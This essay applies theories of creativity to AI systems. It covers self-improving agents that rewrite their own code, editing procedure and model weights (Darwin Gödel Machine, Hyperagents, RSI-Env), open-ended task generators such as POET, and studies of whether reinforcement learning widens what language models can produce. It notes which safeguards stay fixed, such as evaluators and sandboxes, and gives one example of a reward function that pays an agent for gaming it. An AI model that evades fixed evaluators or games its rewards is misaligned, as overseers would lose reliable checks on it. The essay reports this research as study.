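So the framework gives no single answer about whether learning transforms a space, but the agent's outputs are bounded in all three versions. The agent cannot change the possible states, the available actions or the way the environment responds, so whatever it learns, it can produce only sequences that these allow. The queen sacrifice was in that set at 1% as well as at 40%. Before training, it was an aberration in Wiggins's sense, because the program could produce it although it lay outside *C*.

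This conclusion applies to agents, such as MuZero, that choose from a fixed list of actions. It would cover Gizzi and colleagues' robot if the list contained every possible motor command, but not if it contained only the actions the robot knew at first.

Lahikainen and colleagues also suggest that *C* could be the agent's own model of the states rather than the states themselves. MuZero would then transform its space whenever training changed its hidden states in the right way, even though it still played only legal moves.

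### Is a new representation what Boden meant?

Basalla, Schneider and vom Brocke (2020) argue for a similar reading in *Creativity of Deep Learning*. They say that a conceptual space can be a person's mental representation of a problem, and that the features a neural network learns are its equivalent, so ordinary training can be transformational. They classify AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, as a system that transforms its space. They support this with a 1998 paper in which Boden described transformation as adding, removing or altering a dimension of the space.

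This seems a fair reading of Boden, who called a conceptual space a style of thinking. Kekulé changed how chemists pictured benzene without changing how it behaved. AlphaZero's network started training without any human chess concepts, so in some sense it could not yet represent a position in terms of them. If the artefacts are ideas, learning a new concept can be transformational even if every move was already possible.

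Basalla and colleagues, however, find that the transformations in current systems are small and depend heavily on the training data. They also state in their abstract that current methods do not allow changes to the internal representation of a problem, which is hard to reconcile with their classification of AlphaGo Zero.

When bounding a system's outputs, it matters whether the learned representation only helps to choose an output or also determines which outputs are available. Basalla and colleagues describe an autoencoder that compresses three-dimensional models of chairs into short lists of numbers. A designer can blend two chairs by combining their lists. The decoder, the half of the network that turns lists back into models, then makes a new chair from the combined list. If the decoder always turns the same list into the same chair, it can make at most one chair for each list.

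Retraining a decoder can change which outputs are possible, as well as which are likely. Suppose a decoder takes one number, *x*, and produces the point (*x*, 2*x*), so all its outputs lie on one line. If retraining changes the formula to (*x*, 3*x*), the old decoder could not have produced any of the new outputs except (0, 0). The bound "every output is a pair of numbers" still holds, but "the second number is twice the first" no longer does.

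DeLeNoX avoids this problem because it uses its autoencoder only to compare ships and draws them in a separate format that allows a single bar per column. That format rules out a ring, but the restriction would not apply if the decoder drew the ships pixel by pixel.

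## Do systems that write their own tasks or rewrite their own code transform their space?

DeLeNoX's designers fixed its drawing format in advance. It is harder to say what stays fixed in programs that invent the tasks they learn from or edit their own source code. For programs that invent tasks, the first thing to examine is the task language, the notation that specifies each task.

### Obstacle courses made from eight numbers

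POET invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains neural networks to cross them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, started it with one flat course and one untrained network. It then repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to courses that its networks can already cross. It keeps a changed course only if a network scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out hopeless and trivial courses, and it favours courses unlike the earlier ones.
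2. It trains each network on its own course.
3. It tries each network on the other courses, and replaces a course's network if one from elsewhere does better.

The walker earns points mainly by moving forward and loses 100 for falling. In POET, a course counts as solved when a network reaches the end with at least 230 points.

Eight numbers describe a course. Six give the minimum and maximum stump height, gap width and step height. The other two give the number of steps in a staircase and the roughness of the ground. A random seed determines the remaining details.

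POET solved courses that ordinary training could not. Wang and colleagues took three of its courses, each with one kind of obstacle, and trained new networks directly on each course five times. The best scores were low (17.9, 39.6 and 13.6) because the networks learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid falling.

Without copying networks between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest of three classes. In one case, copying improved a network that had learned to shuffle over flat ground without standing up. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it learned to stand and jump, and later copied the upright version back to the flat course. There it scored 349, compared with 309 for a shuffling network given the same amount of training.

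The notation limits the courses POET can produce. However long POET runs, no gap will be wider than 10 units and no stump taller than 5. Stump heights change in steps of 0.2, so there are 26 possible heights and 351 ranges from lowest to highest. Gap widths also have 351 ranges, so there are 351² = 123,201 combinations of the two, before counting the other settings. No course can include a ceiling or a moving platform, because none of the eight numbers describes one. Wang and colleagues expected POET to eventually "max out" the difficulty.

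The walkers' networks also have a fixed format, with about 2,800 adjustable numbers each. Direct training searched the same space of possible settings and didn't find one that let a walker jump the wide gaps, so POET's advantage was that it searched that space more effectively.

### Terrain drawn by a growing network

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) gave the program a richer notation. Each course is now defined by a small pattern-producing network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The first networks are simple and produce flat ground or slopes. Random changes can then add nodes and connections, so later networks can produce more intricate terrain.

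Wang and colleagues say these networks could in theory express any landscape at any resolution. But each network returns only one height for each position, so no network, however large, can produce an overhang or a tunnel.

The new notation also needed a new measure of novelty, because it dropped the eight numbers that the old measure compared. Enhanced POET ranks all its walkers by how well they do on each course, and treats two courses as different if their rankings differ. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it may come first on a course full of high stumps. Whether a course counts as new therefore depends on which walkers exist and what they have learned so far.

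The team compared the two versions by counting the courses that were new, suitably difficult and eventually solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, although slightly more slowly after 30,000. Both counts are medians over five runs.

Late courses were also very hard to solve by training on them directly. The team chose one from each of five runs and trained new networks on them with two standard algorithms, allowing as much computation as Enhanced POET had used. Neither algorithm solved any of the five.

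Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses needing more training. They still expect the count to level off eventually, because this walker can physically cross only so much terrain. This is a practical version of Wiggins's point about finite spaces, since the walker's body limits how much of the notation's endless variety the program can use.

The researchers replaced POET's eight numbers with pattern-producing networks after seeing that the old notation would run out of new tasks. POET could not have made the switch itself, because its random changes only altered the numbers.

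### Environments written as code

POET scores the walker with the same formula on every course. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes each new environment as a program, including the reward the agent is trained to maximize. The system also uses a language model, instead of a person, to judge which tasks are interesting.

A general-purpose programming language can describe overhangs and moving platforms, as well as tasks that don't involve crossing terrain. In principle it can describe any environment that a computer can simulate. In practice the tasks also depend on what the simulator supports, what the agent's body can do and what code the language model generates.

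The drawback is that the notation no longer reveals much about the tasks. The widest possible gap is visible in POET's list of settings, but Rice's theorem rules out a general method for finding such limits in arbitrary programs, so knowing that every environment is a valid program excludes very little.

Scores are also harder to interpret. A score of 230 means much the same on every POET course, but when each task has its own reward function, a high score may only show that the reward was easy to earn. For example, a reward function meant for crossing a bridge might accidentally reward the agent for standing on it.

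A system that writes its own tasks may produce new ones each time, but it uses the same method to produce them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that agents in these systems do not rewrite the mechanism that improves them.

### An agent that edits its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was worthwhile. Nobody can supply such proofs for most changes to a modern AI system. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests its changes instead of proving that they are worthwhile.

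Their agents write software. Each consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains its prompts, its tools and its way of working. The code can change but the model cannot. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The language model studies logs of the parent's test results and proposes one improvement.
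3. The parent implements the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems to fix in real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, so choosing the winner by its score on those tasks probably exaggerated the gain. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks used in the search and may be too high for the same reason.

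Two controls help show where the gains came from. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so a bad edit made later progress harder. The full system did better than both. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored below their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded those two.

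The improvements also carried over to other models. The SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original code solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the original code solved 23.0% and the evolved code solved 33.0%.

Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. If that test used 200 tasks, as the model comparison did, the difference is nine tasks and could be partly due to chance.

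Many of the edits were practical. The first agent could only view or replace whole files with its editing tool, while later agents could work on a few lines at a time. Later agents also made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose the best.

Probably none of this made new programs possible. The first agent could already run shell commands, which can write any text to any file, so it could in principle have written every program its descendants wrote. A better editing tool, like the macro for A–B–C, mostly helps a limited search reach distant results. That can still change the reachable set in practice, because each agent has a time limit.

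*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several variations on this design. For example, the Huxley-Gödel Machine takes account of how an agent's whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers wrote the prompt for its second step, and the agents cannot change that prompt. The goal in the prompt is a better coding agent, which works well when the task is also coding, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

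*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the code that solves tasks and the code that makes edits into one program, and the system can edit all of it. If a second program had been added to edit the editor, that second program would itself have been fixed. The editing code starts with an instruction to modify any part of the code, and later versions can rewrite that instruction too.

On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The team then tried two other kinds of task in the same run, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on unseen tasks over five runs, where 1 is the maximum for paper review.

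| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Editing procedure fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The improvement in paper-review scores is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, whereas a coin toss would get about half right. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine scored nearly as well on both tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that an editable procedure can replace some human tailoring, but not that it does much better than human tailoring.

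The best evidence that the system learned something general about editing comes from a transfer test. The team used programs that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots to produce graders for olympiad mathematics solutions. They froze the editing procedure for 50 rounds, so any difference had to come from earlier learning. The original procedure produced a median gain of zero, while the transferred programs gained 0.630. Transferring only the editing part gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for only the task-solving part.

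These graders also scored zero at first because of formatting errors. When the team instead started from a published grader and ran the full system for 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The advantage of starting with transferred programs seems to shrink over time. After 200 rounds with everything editable, runs that began with them scored 0.640 and runs that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

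Among other things, the evolved programs kept records of their scores and notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, a version had become far too lenient, accepting 94% of papers. The next version had stricter criteria.

In a separate experiment, the system could also change how it chose parents from the archive. It started by choosing at random, and in all five runs it arrived at variants of a standard formula for balancing good options against untried ones:

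score + *w* × √(ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1))

Here *n* is the number of offspring an agent already has, *N* is the total for all agents and *w* sets how much weight untried agents get. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the method the researchers had designed, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The formula was published in 2002, so it was probably in the language model's training data.

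Hyperagents' designers list the language model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of rounds as fixed, and report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes the system as fully open-ended.

### Training the model as well

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent retrain its own language model as well as rewrite its code. The study gave Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, a very simple program to run in and up to thirty hours to improve itself. Each accepted version carries out the next round of research. A separate controller runs the training service and keeps the official tests out of the agent's reach. It also checks that each new version works, but doesn't require it to score higher than the old one.

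In one run, the goal was to use knowledge more accurately, and the agent saw no benchmark scores. Its first accepted update changed the code and raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. The improved system had improved itself again, but the process lasted only two steps. The same run reduced the agent's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 65.2% to 53.0%.

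Another run had no specific goal beyond improving the agent's abilities. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose to 73.2%, while its score on SimpleQA fell to 77.2%. Its score on 30 competition mathematics problems rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a gain of only three correct answers in 90 attempts.

The agent's SimpleQA score fell to 65.6% when it could see its results and had the explicit goal of improving them. Stronger outside models, including GPT-6 Astra, did not consistently improve the agent more than it improved itself, though they used much less of the available time. Of the four runs in which the agent improved itself without benchmark feedback, only two changed the model's weights.

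Results from single runs of such systems need some caution. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods by which web-browsing agents learn from written notes. The methods increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. One method raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points when the tasks came in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled them. These agents did not edit their own code or weights, but RSI-Env's agents also carry notes and other results forward, so early accidents could affect later rounds similarly.

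### Bounded by a test

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. A system capable of open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or mechanisms by which it improves, and nothing fixed outside the system constrains it. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers concerned the bounded kind.

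The Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded. Hyperagents is harder to classify because it changes its improvement procedure but not the evaluator. RSI-Env is closer to being open-ended when the agent sees no benchmark, since the agent must then invent its own tests and decide what counts as progress, and the official tests are used only to measure the result.

A system can be called "bounded" here even if no one can state what it will never produce. A fixed evaluator serves as *E*: it scores outputs but does not by itself limit them. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine has a completely fixed coding test, but its agents can write any Python program. POET's limit on gaps comes from its notation and would hold under any scoring formula.

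### What stays fixed

The table shows what each system can change by itself. A task language counts as fixed if the notation stays the same, even when the system writes new tasks in it.

| System | Task language | Agent code | Underlying model | Evaluator | Execution environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Fixed: eight numbers | Fixed | Changeable: walkers' weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Enhanced POET | Fixed: one height per position | Fixed | Changeable: walkers' weights | Fixed for success, changeable for novelty | Fixed |
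| OMNI-EPIC | Fixed: program code | Fixed | Fixed: task-writing model | Changeable for rewards, fixed for interest | Fixed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed: coding benchmark | Changeable, except how it proposes edits and picks parents | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Fixed: benchmarks | Changeable, including how it makes edits | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| RSI-Env | Fixed: written goal | Changeable | Changeable | Fixed for official tests, changeable for its own | Fixed |

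The execution environment is the simulator for the first three systems, and the sandbox and outside services for the others. It is fixed in every row, but that does not establish whether it excludes anything worth excluding.

### Where Wiggins and Taylor disagree

Applying Wiggins's criteria requires specifying *R*. For POET and Enhanced POET, *R* could be the format for obstacle courses, and for OMNI-EPIC, the rules for a valid program. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, it could be the benchmark's standard for a correct answer, and for RSI-Env, the controller's check that a new version works. On this reading, none of the six systems can change its *R*, so none is transformational in Boden's sense.

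The systems differ in whether they change *T*. The first three write new tasks by the same method throughout, so they explore. The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and RSI-Env change how their agents look for solutions, which is a change of *T*. They also come closer to meeting Wiggins's awareness condition, because their agents can read and edit their own code. Hyperagents also changes how it searches for new *T*s.

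Taylor's criteria depend on whether observers need new concepts to describe what appears. OMNI-EPIC perhaps has the best claim to be transformational on this test. An observer whose model covered only walking over rough ground would need a new concept to describe a task about stacking blocks, and a language model could write such a task without any change to the system's rules.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits look less impressive by the same test, because software engineers already had the concepts of line-by-line editing, retrying a failed task and asking for a second opinion. Adding these to an agent that lacked them would be expansive at most in Taylor's terms. The same applies to the notes and the selection formula that Hyperagents produced. OMNI-EPIC may therefore be transformational under Taylor's definition while only exploring under Wiggins's. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its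 *T* in Wiggins's framework, but it produces nothing that needs a new concept in Taylor's sense.

Even POET is less clear-cut if *R* includes its test for suitable difficulty. A course that every network fails now may become acceptable after more training. The rule is still "between 50 and 300", so *R* has not changed for Wiggins, who treats it as a written expression. For Ritchie, only the effects of the rules matter, and the set of acceptable courses has changed, so POET could count as transforming its space every time a walker learns to jump a little further.

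## Does reinforcement learning take a language model beyond what it could already produce?

When one of RSI-Env's agents retrained its own language model, its score on factual questions rose by three points. The model may have become able to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may just have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If training only ever improved reliability, developers could test a model before training and treat the result as a limit on what it could do afterward.

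### Learning from answers that a program can check

Most research on this question concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to improve models at mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check. Researchers usually call the model before this training the base model. A typical round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
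2. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or by running tests on code. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each answer with the group's average. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and the tokens in below-average answers less likely.

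Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it can learn only from its own answers. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their scores all equal the group's average and the model learns nothing from them.

### What pass@k can and can't show

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show whether a model has gained new abilities or become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 60% chance on 50 of them and no chance on the rest. Its average accuracy has risen from 10% to 30%, but it can now solve only half as many problems.

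Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In the example, pass@1 rises from 10% to 30%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. When *k* is large, the average pass@*k* over many problems approximates the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

It is only an approximation. Because softmax gives every text some probability, a model that samples without truncation can in principle produce every correct solution before any training. What 256 samples reveal is a much smaller set. A solution with probability 1 in 10,000 appears in 256 samples only about 2.5% of the time:

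1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.025

If training raises the probability to 1 in 100, the solution appears about 92% of the time. Anyone comparing the two tests would probably conclude that the model had gained an ability, although the base model could already produce the solution. They would have needed about 6,900 samples from the base model for an even chance of seeing it.

Truncation complicates this because many tests use top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. Training can make a previously dropped token likely enough to keep, so a text that was impossible under those settings becomes possible.

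### Evidence that training narrows a model's reach

The best-known evidence for a limit comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

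A model can reach the right number by luck, especially over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where luck is an even less likely explanation because an answer must pass a set of tests.

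However, a distilled model, which is trained on solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every *k* tested. So even on this evidence, what the base model can already produce limits reinforcement learning but not every kind of training.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared base and trained models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the base model did. Most comparisons allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question.

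| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some gains and losses would occur even without training, because a model may solve a very hard question in one test and miss it in the next. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so 48 gains against 175 losses is strong evidence of narrowing. The differences in the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

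Most of the benefit of training came on questions that both the trained model and its base model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model got 96% of questions right at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model got 28% right at the first attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but after 1,024 attempts it had reached 30% and the base model 40%. On a few puzzles, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

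A smaller replication in Verma (2026), *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, is broadly consistent with this picture but is weak evidence for it. On 30 mathematics problems, training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems to 19. The ten problems the base model never solved stayed unsolved, which is perhaps more telling. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this, but accepted that a recipe like ProRL, with many more steps and more varied tasks, might do better. However, the ProRL models in the first two rows of the table lost far more questions than they gained.

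### Mazes that the base model never solved

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, argue that mathematics and programming are the wrong places to look for new abilities, because base models were already trained on so much of both. They trained a vision-language model to give directions through small mazes. The training mazes needed at most five steps, and the test mazes needed up to ten. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the recorded path exactly.

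They report that training extended the model's range from two steps to about six. These figures roughly describe success on the first attempt, and six is generous, since the trained model solved only 0.5% of six-step mazes on its first attempt. With 1,024 attempts, training extended the range from four steps to seven.

| Steps | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts | Random moves, 1,024 attempts |
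|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 61.1% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 27.9% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 17% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 41% | 22% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 14% | 6% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The last column, a calculation added for comparison, shows how a program would do if it knew the path's length and chose each move at random. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of five moves, so 1,024 random attempts would include the right one about 63% of the time.

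The base model did much worse than this. The number of possible answers can't explain its failures, since there are only 1,024 and anyone could list them all. It probably kept making the same kinds of mistake until training corrected them. At six and seven steps, some of the trained model's successes over 1,024 attempts may also be luck. But its 7.6% success rate on a single attempt at five steps is far above the 0.1% expected from random moves, and nothing in the base model's samples suggested that such a rate was possible.

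The model also improved on real maps it had not trained on. On hiking trails, for example, its route score fell from 2.29 before training to 1.47 after, where 1 is the shortest possible route.

### Agents that search for information

An agent that uses tools is limited by how many tool calls it can make per attempt, as well as by its number of attempts. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it must first look up the director and then use the name in another search. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts won't help much unless it already knows part of the answer.

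In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, each with up to *T* rounds of searching. They trained an agent on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions of each kind, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds per attempt.

On questions that needed two dependent searches, the trained agent solved 81 and the base model solved 77. The base model did slightly better with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the trained agent overtook it as *k* grew. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

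The net gain of four questions, from five gained and one lost, could easily be chance. On the mathematics test, which used no searching, the agent gained three problems and lost three, so its total stayed at 84. It hadn't trained on mathematics, so these changes give an idea of how much noise to expect. Zhai and colleagues define an expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. 64 failures can't establish that, because a model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would fail 64 times in a row about 7% of the time.

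Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. They trained another copy on expert searches for the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the questions that needed two dependent searches. The agent trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved. Imitation doesn't always narrow a model's reach, though. Wu and colleagues found that training on written solutions maintained or widened it on all six of their mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

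*KARL* (2026), a paper from the data company Databricks about agents that search large collections of documents, reports a larger gain. Databricks trained one agent for three rounds on writing biomedical reports. On average, the better of two reports from the trained agent then scored higher than the best of 16 from the base model.

Sixteen attempts may be too few to settle the question, because the base models in mathematics often needed tens or hundreds to match the trained ones. The same problem affects another result in *KARL*. The base model failed some training questions in all 16 attempts, and a trained agent solved 37.2% of those at least once in 16 attempts. But a model that solves a question 5% of the time will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Running the base model again on these questions would have shown how many it could solve without training.

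### When does a rare solution catch on?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that training can first narrow a model's reach and later widen it. Their argument starts from how one training step changes the score that softmax turns into a token's probability. In a slightly rearranged form, the expected change for token *v* is

η × π(*v*) × (*A*(*v*) − *Ā*)

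Here η is the learning rate and π(*v*) is the token's current probability. *A*(*v*) measures how well answers with that token do, and *Ā* is the average of *A* over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose a model is choosing between three ways to begin a proof:

| Opening | Probability | Leads to a correct proof | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 60% of the time | +0.125η |
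| Poor | 49.99% | 10% of the time | −0.125η |
| Rare | 0.01% | 90% of the time | +0.000055η |

The average success rate is about 35%. The rare opening is the best of the three, but the familiar one's score rises more than 2,000 times as fast because the model uses it so much more often. Since the probabilities must add to 1, the rare opening soon becomes even rarer. If training stops here, the model is more reliable but its outputs are less varied.

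Once the model uses the familiar opening almost every time, the average success rate is close to 60%. The familiar opening is then no longer better than average, so its score stops rising, while the rare opening is still 30 points above average. If the model happens to try the rare opening often enough, it can replace the familiar one. Yao and colleagues suggest that long training runs can expand what a model is able to produce in this way. This isn't guaranteed, because a real run takes a limited number of samples and the rare opening may never come up.

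Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a behavior must appear in a model's training data for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games set in a small artificial world. In one kind of game, the player has to open a chest with a key or a hammer. The key usually works, but it sometimes jams, and in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer will open it. After two failures with the key, it is usually best to switch to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a player switching in time, and then applied reinforcement learning.

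The expected number of successful groups predicted whether a model would learn to switch. A group of attempts is successful if at least one attempt switches and wins. If each attempt does so with probability *q*, a group of *N* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, and the expected number is the sum of these probabilities over all groups. The chance of learning to switch was 10% at about 10 expected successful groups, 50% at 35 and 90% at 80.

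Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000. The usual training run had 102,400 attempts, or 25,600 groups of four. Each group has a 0.04% chance of success, so a run should have about 10 successful groups, and about one run in ten should learn to switch. With four times as many attempts, a run should have about 41 successful groups, and slightly more than half of runs should learn to switch.

The experiments fit this well. When the switch appeared in one of every 232 relevant decisions in the games, no run with the usual budget learned it, and training made switching even rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the predicted 15.1. The threshold of 35 applies only to this world and training method, and the largest model had 85 million parameters, so the numbers won't carry over directly to larger models.

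The same reasoning helps explain the other results. Databricks removed questions that the base model always or never solved before training its search agents, so most groups provided a training signal. The base model in the maze study never solved a five-step maze, but Shen and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct move before the first mistake, so an answer could score above zero without reaching the exit. They also used a curriculum that mixed very short mazes with ones at the edge of the model's ability. Without these two measures, every group on a five-step maze might have scored zero.

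Learning in the chest game also spread to cases where the model had never succeeded. The game had nine rules like the one about the key and the hammer, and most runs learned to switch for all nine or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. So a model may be able to learn a task without succeeding at it during training, provided it succeeds at enough similar ones.

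### Boden's categories as a mathematics test

How far such learning spreads probably depends on how similar the new task is. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested this with three kinds of mathematics problem based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They trained small Qwen models on about 1,000 problems at a time and then tested them on problems that differed in a specific way:

- **Exploratory** problems need a familiar method on a harder case. A model might learn to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, and then have to do the same for a twelve-sided figure.
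- **Compositional** problems combine two methods the model has learned separately. After practising the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the factoring of polynomials, it might have to find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factor into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1.
- **Transformative** problems look familiar but need a different approach. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which it can do case by case. The test asks for the number of words of length *n* from *n* − 1 copies each of A, B and C. Going through the cases is now hopeless, but there are 3ⁿ words in all, and only three of them use one letter too many times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

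Training helped most on the exploratory problems, although unevenly. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on the two easiest levels of problems about the greatest common divisor of whole numbers raised accuracy on the third level from 6% to 10%, but accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

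On the compositional problems, the models got much better at the separate skills but almost always failed to combine them. Accuracy on the transformative problems stayed near zero in most categories. The exception was problems about matrix rank, where the base model did unusually well and training lowered its accuracy.

This suggests that training on one method mostly strengthens that method, sometimes at the expense of others. It doesn't show that the model couldn't produce the other approaches, because Sun and colleagues measured accuracy in these training experiments rather than pass@k with a large *k*. The models were also small, so the results are weak evidence about the frontier systems behind recent mathematical discoveries.

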